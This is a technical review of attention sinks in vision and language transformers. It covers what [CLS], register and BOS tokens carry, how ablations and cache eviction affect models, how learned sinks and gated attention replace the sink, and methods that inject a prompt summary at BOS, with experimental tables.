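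Another experiment tested whether the rest of the model needs the global information in these tokens. Setting the selected neurons to zero everywhere, without adding a register, lowered the base OpenCLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet from 71.3 to 55.6 percent. Jiang and colleagues then gave each attention head an extra key and value, calculated by averaging an added register's keys and values over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3 percent, even though the extra key and value were the same for every image.

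For this task, the other tokens in OpenCLIP had to have something to attend to, but it didn't have to describe the particular image. This fits the no-op and reference readings better than the summary reading, even though the model's attention is bidirectional. Darcet and colleagues had noticed that OpenCLIP's value matrices seem to filter out what is unusual about high-norm patches. So a linear classifier trained on the hidden vector could detect information that the attention heads never pass on.

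The largest DINOv2 model seems different. Lappe and Giese's result implies that some of the image-specific information in its registers reaches [CLS], because registers that contributed the same vector for every image could not reproduce which images the full [CLS] output treats as similar. Replacing the registers' values with their averages in that model would test this more directly.

### What patches take from [CLS]

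These experiments concern what [CLS] collects, but if it holds a summary, other tokens should also get information from it. In November 2026, Ma, Garg and Lucey tested this in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, using the large DINOv2 model and 100 photographs. They selected background patches that received more attention from [CLS] in the last layer than any part of the main objects did.

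These patches first attended unusually strongly to [CLS], with their average weight on it reaching 0.40 at layer 15. Their vectors became much longer from about layer 17, and [CLS] began to attend heavily to them around layers 18 to 20. To test whether the early attention causes the later changes, Ma and colleagues capped each patch's attention weight on [CLS] in every layer and redistributed the excess to the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights.

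| Largest permitted weight on [CLS] | Length of selected patches | Length of ordinary background patches | Attention from [CLS] to selected patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 523 | 54 | 0.286 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 53 | 0.247 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 52 | 0.216 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 50 | 0.139 |
| 0 | 124 | 49 | 0.115 |

The steady decline is good evidence that attention to [CLS] helps produce the long vectors, but this attention can't be the only cause. The selected patches' vectors were still more than twice as long as ordinary ones when the patches could not attend to [CLS].

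Ma and colleagues propose that patches become more like [CLS] each time they attend to it. They prove this for a simplified transformer without feed-forward networks or normalisation, in which the [CLS] vector keeps its direction and doubles in length in each layer. Let ρ be the largest distance between any patch and [CLS], divided by the length of [CLS]. If every patch always puts at least a weight ε on [CLS], then

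ρ(next layer) ≤ (1 − ε/2) · ρ(this layer)

With ε = 0.4, the relative distance shrinks by at least a fifth per layer and falls to a third or less of its initial value after five layers. The proof describes all patches becoming alike, so it doesn't explain why only a few do in practice.

Blocking the patches' attention to [CLS] also improved some results without retraining. When OpenCLIP had to label each part of an image in one test, the overlap between its labeled regions and the correct ones rose from 33.4 to 40.5 percent. Information from [CLS] can therefore damage a patch's description of its own part of the image.

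The experiments do not show how much of this is a summary in the sense of the equation. Blocking attention to [CLS] removes the whole term a·v0, including any part of v0 that is the same for every image, and the long vectors could depend on that constant part. Averaging the [CLS] value over many images, as Jiang and colleagues did with their register, would separate the constant part from the part that varies between images.

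Developers can also train such tokens to pass on global information. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes a model that processes several images together and adds registers to each one. The model uses the registers to collect information and exchange it between images, and they remain useful for later tasks instead of being discarded. Global tokens in long-document encoders play a similar role.

Bidirectional attention allows a heavily attended token to hold a summary of the text, and there is good evidence that this happens in several encoders. Whether the token holds a summary, and whether other tokens use it, depends on the training objective and the layer. In BERT's first layer, for example, [CLS] has the same value vector for every text, so that vector cannot summarize the text.

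## What is lost when attention to the first position is removed

The first token of a causal model cannot hold a summary of the text, yet many causal models break down when later tokens can no longer attend to it. Whether this damage is evidence that the token stores something important depends on what the experiment changed. Researchers have removed the token itself, removed heads that attend to it, and trained models that give heads another way to have no effect.

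### What each intervention changes

These interventions affect the two terms of o = a·v0 + (1 − a)·m differently. The example below uses a = 0.8, v0 = (0.1, 0) and m = (2, 1).

| Intervention | Output | Length |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.48, 0.2) | 0.52 |
| Set v0 to zero | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.45 |
| Remove the first position | (2, 1) | 2.24 |
| Set the head's whole output to zero | (0, 0) | 0 |

When the first position is removed, the softmax rescales the remaining weights so that they sum to one again. If the first position had weight a, each remaining weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − a), which is 5 in this example and 20 if a is 0.95. A head that added almost nothing to the residual stream now adds a large vector, even though the first position's value vector, v0, contributed very little.

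Of the three interventions, only setting v0 to zero tests what the first position's value contributes, because the other two also change or remove what the head takes from the rest of the text. When Fu and colleagues set v0 to zero in the Qwen3 heads that attend most to the first position, the models' average scores did not fall.

### Dropping the first tokens from memory

While a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The cache grows with the text. Keeping only the most recent tokens saves memory, but Xiao and colleagues found in 2023 that this method fails as soon as the first tokens are dropped from the cache.

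The table shows perplexity on 400,000 tokens of books. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The cache held 4,096 tokens for Llama 2 and 2,048 for the other models.

| Model | No first tokens kept | One kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT 7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
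| Pythia 12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon 7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Xiao and colleagues recommend keeping four tokens and suggest that the models need several because their training texts did not all start with the same token. But in this table, only Llama 2 gains from keeping more than one.

"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" attributes the collapse to the softmax. Removing the first tokens removes most of the softmax's denominator, which changes the attention weights of all the remaining tokens. The oldest token left in the cache cannot replace the first tokens, because the model computed its key when there were other tokens before it.

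The lost tokens do not seem to have stored necessary information about the text. On a 65,000-token book, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 without the first tokens and 5.40 with four of them. When Xiao and colleagues replaced those four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was 5.60.

A slower method discards the cache and reprocesses the most recent tokens from scratch for every new token. The original first tokens are absent here too, but the oldest token in the window is now at position zero and can become a sink. Keeping the first four tokens gives about the same perplexity and is up to 22 times faster. The models therefore need some token to act as the first token, but it hardly matters which one.

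Keeping the first tokens remains a standard fix. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) describes a window that reserves four places for them and notes that adding a learned sink to an existing model would require further training.

### Models trained with and without a fixed BOS token

The way developers prepare training data determines how much a model depends on its BOS token. Barbero and colleagues tested this with models of about 120 million parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens in chunks of 2,048. With the ordinary causal mask, a token can attend to earlier documents in the same chunk. Some of the models instead used a document mask, which restricts attention to the token's own document. Some models also had a fixed BOS token, which came first in every chunk and was visible to all the other tokens in it.

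The researchers then measured the loss and the sink rate (using a threshold of 0.3) on 100 texts, with and without a BOS token in front.

| Training | BOS at test | Sink rate, % | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask, fixed BOS | Yes | 90.84 | 2.69 |
| Causal mask, fixed BOS | No | 0.05 | 7.56 |
| Causal mask, no fixed BOS | No | 65.15 | 2.70 |
| Document mask, fixed BOS | Yes | 90.56 | 2.67 |
| Document mask, fixed BOS | No | 0.00 | 7.78 |
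| Document mask, BOS before each document | Yes | 83.33 | 2.67 |
| Document mask, BOS before each document | No | 50.24 | 2.68 |

A loss of 2.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 15, and a loss of 7.56 to about 1,900. But the model trained without a fixed BOS token reached almost the same loss as the best result in the first pair of rows, by using whatever token came first as its sink. A model therefore doesn't need a fixed BOS token to predict well, unless it was trained with one.

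The last two rows also show that a model can learn to use BOS without depending on it. This model probably did so because some of its training chunks began in the middle of a document and had no BOS token.

Xiao and colleagues found a similar contrast in models with 160 million parameters. An ordinary model's perplexity rose from 18.05 to 27.87 when they dropped the first tokens from the cache. A model trained with a learned token at the start of every text had a perplexity of 18.01 when that was the only initial token they kept, and 1,235 when they dropped it.

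These collapses happen because the heads learned their queries, keys and values with the BOS token present. Removing the token takes away no information about the text, since the causal mask makes the fixed BOS token's vectors the same for every input. The collapses are evidence that the heads depend on the token, but they are equally compatible with the no-op and reference readings.

### Removing whole heads

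If a head that attends to the first position does nothing, removing it should do no harm. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, using 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families. They compared 12 ways of identifying inactive heads, including the average weight on the first position, the length of the value vectors and the length of the head's output. For each input, they set the outputs of the selected heads to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

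On average, 12.2 percent of heads could be removed while keeping accuracy within 1 percent of the original, compared with 4.6 percent when heads were selected only by their weight on the first position. The comparison slightly favors the larger figure because it uses the best of the other 11 measures for each model. Still, one measure, the average length of a head's output divided by the average for its layer, was among the top three for 13 of the 14 models.

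| Model | Removable by first-position weight, % | Removable by best other measure, % |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.56 | 17.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.01 | 10.97 |
| OLMo 2 7B DPO | 2.14 | 20.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.25 | 7.54 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.04 | 9.88 |

The weight on the first position is a poor guide to a head's output, partly because the output also depends on the head's value vectors. A head that puts little weight on the first position still produces almost nothing if all its value vectors are short. The weight also depends heavily on the type of text. Selecting 15 percent of the heads in OLMo 2 7B Instruct by this weight required a threshold of 0.077 on MMLU but 0.265 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The thresholds for output length varied less, at 0.457 on MMLU and 0.435 on PIQA.

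The selected heads change with every input, so these percentages do not mean that developers could permanently delete 12 percent of them. The exact figures are also sensitive to the 1 percent limit. The two Llama 3.1 8B models differ greatly in the first column, although Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that fine-tuning hardly changes how heads attend.

Barbero and colleagues counted about 470 heads with a strong sink on BOS in Llama 3.1 8B, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove only about 175 heads from that model, even with the better measure. The two studies used different texts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many heads with a strong sink still do something useful. They may be active at a few tokens in each text, or their v0 may matter. We cannot distinguish these possibilities by removing the whole head.

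### Heads with similar sinks and opposite effects

The same problem affects a 2026 experiment by Yoo and colleagues on Qwen2.5-Omni. They removed one head at a time and measured accuracy on AVHBench's two tests of resistance to false visual details and false sounds. The table shows the results for six of the heads.

| Head | Attention to the sink | Change in accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 3 | 0.755 | +1.36 |
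| Layer 18, head 12 | 0.663 | +1.14 |
| Layer 11, head 6 | 0.700 | +0.70 |
| Layer 14, head 12 | 0.750 | −1.76 |
| Layer 16, head 14 | 0.877 | −2.68 |
| Layer 24, head 10 | 0.776 | −3.91 |

The first and fourth heads attend to the sink almost equally, but removing one improved performance and removing the other reduced it. So we can't tell whether a head is useful from how much it attends to the sink. The effects are modest, since each overall change adds together the changes on the two tests. The researchers also chose these heads as clear examples of improvement and decline, so the heads are not typical.

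Yoo and colleagues infer that the sink's value vectors contain functional information. This does not follow, because each of these heads also puts between 12 and 34 percent of its attention on other tokens. Removing the head removes their contribution too, which may be what harmed the model. To test the sink's value vectors, one would have to set v0 to zero in these heads and leave the rest of their output unchanged.

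In another experiment, setting the largest entry of the sink's key to zero while keeping the heads sharply reduced attention to the sink across the layers. Accuracy also fell on two sets of questions about videos. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 65.8 to 61.3 percent on the first set and from 54.1 to 48.6 percent on the second. SALMONN2+'s fell from 56.7 to 51.1 percent and from 51.7 to 37.8 percent.

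Yoo and colleagues conclude that the first position's key carries meaningful information that shapes attention. The key does affect attention, but a key that is the same for every text can do that too. Heads that can no longer match the first position's key have to spread their weight over other tokens, so (1 − a)·m grows, much as it does when the first tokens leave the cache. The no-op reading therefore also predicts harm in this case.

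### An extra term in the softmax denominator

If heads attend to the first position because their weights have to sum to one, a model that relaxes this rule should not need the sink. In 2023, the programmer Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the softmax denominator:

w(j) = exp s(j) / (1 + Σₗ exp s(l))

The weights can now sum to less than one. The formula is equivalent to adding an imaginary token whose key and value are both zero, so its score is always 0 and it contributes nothing to the output.

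Xiao and colleagues trained one of their small models this way, but it still relied on its first tokens. Its perplexity was 18.01 with the first four tokens in the cache, 19.90 with one and 29,214 with none. This may be because the extra term is too small for long texts. For a head to reduce its output to a tenth with 1,000 tokens in view, each token would need a score of about −9.1.

A learned sink avoids this by replacing the 1 with exp b, where b is a number that each head learns during training:

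w(j) = exp s(j) / (exp b + Σₗ exp s(l))

In the same example, b = 9.1 would reduce the output to a tenth even if all 1,000 tokens had a score of 0. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) sets b to zero at the start of training, so the formula is identical to Miller's until training changes b.

To see what the extra term does, let Z be the sum of exp s(l) over the real tokens. Each weight is then the ordinary softmax weight multiplied by Z / (Z + exp b). Because this factor is the same for every token, the head's output is

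o = σ(log Z − b) · (ordinary output)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the sigmoid function. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves this equivalence. The factor is close to 1 when some tokens match the query well and close to 0 when none do.

This factor is the counterpart of the gate 1 − a in ordinary attention, with b in place of the first position's score. The learned sink can therefore replace a first position whose value vector is zero. Unlike the first position's score, which can vary between queries, b is the same for every query. Both factors still vary because Z does.

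### What models do with a learned sink

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned sink of this kind in two models with public weights. The larger model has 36 layers with 64 heads each, and one sink value per head, for a total of 2,304. The layers alternate between full attention and a window of 128 tokens. In the windowed layers, most tokens in a long text cannot attend to the first position, but the sink value is in the softmax denominator for every token.

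*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) uses the same design and reports that it greatly improved models that combine the two kinds of layer. With it, these models matched or surpassed models with full attention in every layer.

Gu and colleagues tried adding extra keys with a value of zero, which are similar to the learned sink. Models with these keys predicted text about as well as ordinary ones, but deleting the keys after training significantly reduced performance. A model can therefore depend heavily on a component that contains nothing about the text, just as it can depend on BOS.

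Fu and colleagues compared ordinary attention, learned sinks and gates (described below) in models trained from scratch. The table shows the average score on ten benchmarks.

| Parameters | Ordinary attention | Learned sink | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 39.54 | 40.31 | 40.43 |
| 1 billion | 42.59 | 43.27 | 42.69 |
| 2 billion | 45.46 | 46.35 | 46.30 |

Both alternatives did slightly better at every size, by less than one point. This is weak evidence of an improvement, but there is no sign that the models lost anything.

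A learned sink doesn't always replace the first token completely. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that gpt-oss-20b still has sinks at the BOS token, particularly in the middle layers. The paper suggests that the model still needs BOS to add a constant vector to the other tokens, which the learned sink cannot do because it has no value vector. Fu and colleagues note that the first token in DeepSeek-V4 can also receive substantial attention, even though that model has learned sinks.

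This explanation fits the reference reading, and Gu and colleagues' experiments give it some indirect support. When they gave the extra key a fixed value vector and made that vector longer, the sink moved back to the first token. Attention seems to shift away from a sink that adds a large, unlearned vector. But nobody has shown that the first token's value is what gpt-oss needs. Another possible reason is that the score between a query and the BOS key can change from one receiving position to the next, while b cannot.

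### Gated attention

A gate lets a head reduce its output directly. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the residual stream at the receiving position:

o′(i) = σ(w · x(i)) · o(i)

Here x(i) is the normalised residual stream at position i and w is a learned vector for that head. If the gate is close to zero, the output is small whatever the attention weights are, so the head does not need to attend to the first position. In another version, each entry of the output has its own gate.

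The researchers tested many variants in a model trained on 400 billion tokens. The model has 15 billion parameters and uses 2.5 billion of them for each token. The table shows the share of attention on the first token, the largest activation averaged over layers, perplexity and the MMLU score.

| Gate | First token, % | Largest activation | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 1,053 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
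| One per entry of each head's output | 4.8 | 94 | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| One per head | 7.3 | 98 | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1 | 286 | 5.801 | 60.06 |
| Applied to the value vectors | 29.7 | 125 | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| Same for every input | 36.4 | 471 | 5.917 | 59.02 |
| Cannot fall below 0.5 | 45.1 | 892 | 5.900 | 60.05 |

The sink nearly disappeared only when each head could switch itself off at each position, as expected under the no-op reading. The gates that failed to remove the sink did not allow this. A gate that cannot fall below 0.5 can never switch a head off, and the model with this gate had almost as strong a sink as the one with no gate. A shared gate cannot switch off one head while leaving the others on. A gate on the value vectors depends on the token that supplies the value, so it cannot close for one receiving position and open for another.

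Without the sink, the heads still did little most of the time, but they switched off through low gate values instead of attention to the first token. The average gate value was 0.116 with one gate per entry and 0.172 with one per head. Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-Next, a later model with gates, where a few heads were consistently active and many others had very low gate values.

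Removing the sink does not fully explain the gain in performance. The gate on the value vectors improved perplexity nearly as much as the best gates, but left almost 30 percent of the attention on the first token. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the gate's non-linearity, which lets a head compute functions that two successive matrix multiplications cannot.

The sink may matter more when developers extend a model to longer texts than it was trained on. On RULER, a test of long-context abilities, models with gates scored 79.8 at 32,000 tokens, and those without scored 79.5. After an extension to 128,000 tokens, the models with gates scored 58.8 at that length, and those without scored 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suggest that sinks adapt poorly to the changed position encoding, but they offer no rigorous explanation.

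Gates may not reduce the sink as much in very small models. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, could not reproduce the large reduction with models of about one million parameters. In their experiments, changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink.

### Open-weight models that use these methods

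By late 2026, several major developers of open-weight models had adopted one of these methods. The gpt-oss models, MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4 use learned sinks, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 use gates. Much of the research on sinks has examined the Llama 2, Llama 3 and original Qwen3 models, which use ordinary softmax attention.

According to Rizwan and colleagues, 24 of the 93 layers in Moonshot's Kimi K3 use gated attention over the whole text. The other 69 use linear attention, which keeps a running record of fixed size instead of assigning softmax weights to earlier tokens. Moonshot's report gives benchmark scores for texts of up to one million tokens, but no measurements of attention to the first token.

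### When a sink is unavoidable

Models that work without a sink may seem to contradict Ran-Milo's 2026 proof that sinks are necessary. The proof concerns a head that must average the tokens after BOS when it reaches a trigger and output zero everywhere else. It rests on several assumptions:

- Every text starts with the same BOS token and contains exactly one trigger. Separate entries in each token's vector mark it as BOS, trigger or ordinary.
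- The remaining entries are random for every token except BOS. They are independent and come from a continuous distribution with a bounded density.
- The model consists only of attention layers. It has no feed-forward network or residual stream that could correct a head's output.
- The error is the largest over all possible texts of a fixed length, and it must be close to zero.
- The attention weights come from a softmax.

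The last assumption can be weakened. Ran-Milo notes that the proof also works for any attention whose weights always sum to at least some positive constant, as long as adding a token never increases the weight on another token.

A learned sink does not meet this condition. If b is 2.5 and three tokens each have a score of −5, their weights sum to only about 0.002, so the head can output almost nothing without attending to BOS. With a gate, the weights still sum to one, but the model then multiplies the output by a number that can be close to zero. The theorem doesn't include this step, and Ran-Milo explicitly exempts gated attention.

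ReLU attention solves the task without putting any weight on BOS. It replaces negative scores with zero and divides each score by the number of tokens so far, not counting BOS. Suppose the query is 1 at the trigger and 0 elsewhere, and the key is 0 at BOS and 1 at every other token. If BOS is at position 0 and the trigger is at position 3, BOS gets no weight and the tokens at positions 1 to 3 get ⅓ each, so the output at the trigger is their average. At every other position, the weights and the output are all zero.

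In Ran-Milo's experiments, trained models behaved as the theory predicts. At non-trigger positions, one-layer softmax models put nearly all their attention on BOS, while ReLU models put almost none there. The same difference appeared in models with two layers and two heads per layer. The theorem and the results for gates and learned sinks both indicate that a model can avoid the sink if it has another way to switch the head off.

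### What the replacements imply for the summary reading

A learned sink is one number per head, fixed after training, so it carries no information about the current text. It also has no value vector, so it adds nothing to the head's output. A gate depends on the text, but it is computed only from the residual stream at the receiving position and takes nothing from the first position. If heads attended to the first position to get a summary, neither could adequately replace it. But models with these substitutes performed at least as well as ordinary models in comparisons by Qiu and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues.

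This argument is limited because the researchers trained the new models from scratch. A model without a useful first token could learn to get the same information elsewhere, so its success does not prove what the token did in the original model. In causal models, however, the mask rules out a summary at position zero regardless. Most of the evidence from the replacements favours the reading that the position acts as a no-op, though the remaining sinks in gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4 may be an exception.

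It is still unclear what encoders lose when attention to the first position is removed. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort in which gates also reduced extreme attention in BERT and vision transformers. Some of the heavy attention in those models therefore probably lets attention heads do nothing. But a gate on a head's output does not stop [CLS] from collecting information, and a classifier that reads the final [CLS] vector still needs that information.

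## Giving a causal model's first token a summary to carry

The causal mask prevents a language model's first position from collecting a summary of the prompt, but later layers might still be able to use a summary placed there. Many heads already attend mostly to that position, so the summary would reach every later token. Researchers have tried to supply one by changing the mask, copying in a vector from elsewhere, and adding a second model. Accuracy often rises, but the cause is hard to identify because changing the first token can also change how much attention it receives.

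### How BOS Summary works

In November 2026, Zhu and colleagues presented a method that changes only the mask and needs no training. It works while the model reads the prompt:

1. Up to a chosen layer, the model runs as usual and BOS attends only to itself.
2. In the chosen layer, BOS may attend to the whole prompt, including any image tokens. Every other position keeps its causal mask.
3. The layer adds the heads' outputs to the residual stream at BOS.
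4. From the next layer on, the model computes the BOS key and value from the changed vector and keeps them in its cache. Later tokens, including those that the model writes, read them under the ordinary mask.

In the chosen layer, a head's output at BOS is no longer its own value vector v(0) but

o(0) = Σⱼ w(0, j) · v(j)

The sum and the softmax weights w(0, j) now cover all the tokens of the prompt, as they do for [CLS] in BERT, so v0 can differ between prompts in every later layer.

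The change also lets early prompt tokens get information from later ones indirectly. Token 5 cannot attend to token 50, but it can attend to BOS, whose vector now includes some information from token 50. This does not reveal any of the answer, because the information added to BOS comes only from the prompt, which the model has in full before it starts to write.

Training prepares [CLS], but not BOS, to carry a summary. In an unmodified causal model, the BOS query has no effect on the attention weights, so training doesn't adjust it to give some tokens more weight than others. The weights w(0, j) come from matrices that the model learned for other positions, so they may not favour the most relevant tokens.

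### What BOS holds after the change

Zhu and colleagues examined the BOS vector in two models that process images and text, using 500 questions from MMStar, a general test of image understanding. They measured how far the BOS vectors for different prompts lay from their average, relative to that average's length. In the unmodified models, BOS was nearly the same for every prompt, as the causal mask requires. After the change, BOS in Qwen2.5-VL-7B varied about as much as an ordinary prompt token, and in Qwen3-VL-8B it varied more.

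They then tested whether each BOS vector could be matched to its prompt. For each prompt, they averaged the vectors of all the other tokens in the unmodified model. They subtracted the mean over all prompts from these averages and from the BOS vectors, then checked which average each BOS vector resembled most. At the best layer, the match was correct for about 68 percent of prompts in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97 percent in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2 percent by chance.

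BOS therefore carries information about the particular prompt. But the test is an easy one for a summary to pass, because picking one prompt out of 500 takes only about 9 bits, which a rough impression of the picture might supply.

The change also reduced attention to BOS in all five combinations of model and input type that Zhu and colleagues measured. The average weight fell by 2 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 52 points in Qwen3-VL-8B. In the Gemma models with image inputs, most of the freed attention went to image tokens. In Qwen3-VL, nearly all of it went to the question and instructions.

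A large drop in a changes a head's output even if v0 contains nothing useful. If a falls from 0.8 to 0.28, for example, the term (1 − a)·m becomes 3.6 times as long. Qwen3-VL may therefore benefit from reading the prompt directly rather than from the summary. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements fit both explanations. But the attention shift cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama also improved even though its attention hardly changed.

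### Accuracy with BOS Summary

The main experiments covered four models with image inputs and two with text alone. Zhu and colleagues told the models to reason step by step before answering (chain of thought) and applied BOS Summary together with this prompt. For each model and benchmark, they chose the layer using 10 percent of the questions and tested on the rest. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs. M3CoT contains questions about images that require several steps of reasoning.

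| Model | MMStar, chain of thought | MMStar, BOS Summary | M3CoT, chain of thought | M3CoT, BOS Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.60 ± 4.61 | 61.47 ± 2.77 | 62.99 ± 2.33 | 65.14 ± 2.44 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.67 ± 3.60 | 68.07 ± 2.28 | 65.92 ± 1.48 | 68.08 ± 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.67 ± 4.17 | 52.49 ± 1.97 | 49.44 ± 2.75 | 51.73 ± 2.59 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.00 ± 4.70 | 62.58 ± 1.35 | 59.62 ± 2.90 | 61.06 ± 1.10 |

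They also compared BOS Summary with direct answers and two earlier methods. SinkTrack (Liu, Chen and Wang, 2026) injects features of the prompt into BOS, while ZeroTuning (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) only rescales the attention to BOS. BOS Summary had the highest accuracy in all eight comparisons on MMStar and M3CoT, by 0.74 to 2.58 points. The lead was larger than both methods' standard deviations only for Qwen3-VL on M3CoT, so the consistent lead across comparisons is better evidence than any single result.

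Some of the text results show larger gains over chain of thought. QuAC tests question answering in a conversation about a text, and its figures measure the word overlap between the answer and the reference.

| Model and test | Chain of thought | Best of the other methods | BOS Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, RACE (reading) | 78.62 ± 1.11 | 83.31 ± 0.85 | 84.01 ± 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LogiQA (logic) | 42.24 ± 2.51 | 42.71 ± 5.40 | 46.34 ± 3.15 |
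| Llama 3.1 8B, MathQA | 61.24 ± 1.23 | 63.48 ± 2.48 | 64.35 ± 1.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QuAC | 42.69 ± 1.90 | 51.60 ± 1.17 | 48.73 ± 1.91 |
| Gemma 3 12B, RACE | 86.25 ± 0.94 | 86.42 ± 0.91 | 86.78 ± 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 12B, LogiQA | 58.22 ± 2.51 | 59.90 ± 2.51 | 60.34 ± 1.11 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MathQA | 70.05 ± 1.97 | 76.35 ± 1.81 | 77.29 ± 1.41 |
| Gemma 3 12B, QuAC | 57.61 ± 1.00 | 58.80 ± 1.40 | 58.69 ± 1.29 |

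With Llama, BOS Summary raised the chain-of-thought score by 5.4 points on RACE and 6.0 on QuAC, well beyond the variation between runs. But Llama did much better on both tests when it answered directly, without writing out its reasoning, so the method mostly recovered points that were lost by writing it out. This is what one would expect if a model loses track of the passage as it writes and a summary at BOS helps it remember.

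On QuAC, direct answers still scored highest with both models. With three of the four models, BOS Summary also did not score highest on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in a picture. Qwen2.5-VL, for instance, scored 85.01 percent with BOS Summary and 86.47 percent with SinkTrack. On MMBench, another general test of image understanding, the same model scored 85.47 percent with BOS Summary and 86.69 percent with ZeroTuning.

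The gains seem to depend little on the choice of layer. When Zhu and colleagues tried every layer, accuracy was nearly the same over much of the network's depth. This is slightly puzzling, because a summary added later has fewer layers left to use it and should therefore help less.

Fine-tuning could train a model to choose what information to collect at the BOS token and how to use it at other tokens. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned three models with and without BOS Summary, training a small number of added weights.

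| Model | LogiQA, standard | LogiQA, BOS Summary | RACE, standard | RACE, BOS Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.54 | 53.61 | 87.31 | 88.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.83 | 63.44 | 89.19 | 89.88 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.77 | 52.84 | 84.19 | 85.48 |

BOS Summary did better in all six comparisons, but each figure comes from a single training run. The largest gain, 3.07 points, equals 20 more correct answers on LogiQA's 651 test questions.

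### A similar change with almost no effect

In March 2026, Yoo and colleagues also lifted the causal mask for the sink, in every layer from the one where the sink first appears to the second-to-last. The heads' outputs at the sink stayed nearly identical, with small differences only in the last layer. Accuracy rose by 0.09 and 0.17 points on two benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Omni, and by 0.13 and 0.25 points with SALMONN2+.

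Lifting the mask in a single layer worked slightly better than lifting it in several. On AVHBench, lifting it only in layer 5 raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 70.91 to 71.25 percent, while lifting it from layer 3, where the sink first appears, through later layers lowered accuracy to 70.67 percent. Differences this small could be chance.

The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Zhu and colleagues | Yoo and colleagues |
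|---|---|---|
| Position changed | First token | Token with the massive activations |
| Layers changed | One, chosen for each model and benchmark | From the sink's first appearance to the second-to-last, or one fixed layer |
| Measure of the change | Differences between BOS vectors for different prompts | Head outputs at the sink before and after |
| Tests | Images and text, with written reasoning | Video and audio |

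The layer at which the mask changes may explain much of the difference. Once BOS has a massive activation, normalisation hides most of what a later layer adds. If the mask changes earlier, BOS becomes a mixture of tokens before the massive activation forms. In the Llama models, an unmixed vector marks a token as the first, so an early change could stop the sink from forming properly. The 52-point drop in Qwen3-VL would fit this explanation. One could test it by measuring attention to BOS and the size of its largest activation for each choice of layer.

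The measures also differ in sensitivity. Zhu and colleagues subtracted the mean over all prompts, which removes whatever is constant and exposes small differences that a direct comparison of outputs could miss. This cannot be the full explanation, because they also found a large change with their first measure of variation, which kept the constant part.

The position may matter too, since Yoo and colleagues found the massive activations in Qwen2.5-Omni at index 2, not at the first token. Video inputs are also long (11,140 tokens in one of their examples), and an average over so many tokens may retain little detail. A summary may help more when the model writes a long chain of reasoning than when it gives a short answer.

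Another experiment by Yoo and colleagues suggests that a sink's query can pick out useful tokens. They kept only the 20 percent of video and audio tokens that the sink's query matched best in layer 5. Accuracy on AVHBench rose slightly, from 70.91 to 71.38 percent, whereas removing tokens at random lowered it. Choosing tokens this way in layer 3 was worse than random removal, so the query seems to become useful only after a few layers.

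### Injecting features with SinkTrack

SinkTrack, from April 2026, gives BOS information about the prompt without removing the causal mask. Liu and colleagues tried two simpler designs first. In the first, they averaged the features of the text or image into one vector and replaced the BOS value vector in the cache with it. The model then produced meaningless text. According to the equation, this may be because a head with a = 0.8 that used to receive almost nothing from BOS now received 0.8 times a long vector at every later token.

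The second design blended the averaged vector f into the BOS hidden vector h:

new h = α · h + (1 − α) · f

Applying this in every layer raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on M3CoT from 43.8 to 51.0 percent, while applying it only in every fifth layer raised accuracy to 60.0 percent. The model evidently still works when information is added at BOS, as long as enough of the original vector remains.

In every fifth layer of SinkTrack, BOS attends to the features of the prompt instead of to itself. The computation for all other tokens is unchanged. An early version gave BOS only the averaged vector to attend to, so that vector always got a weight of 1. The final version keeps all the features separate, so BOS can weight some more heavily than others.

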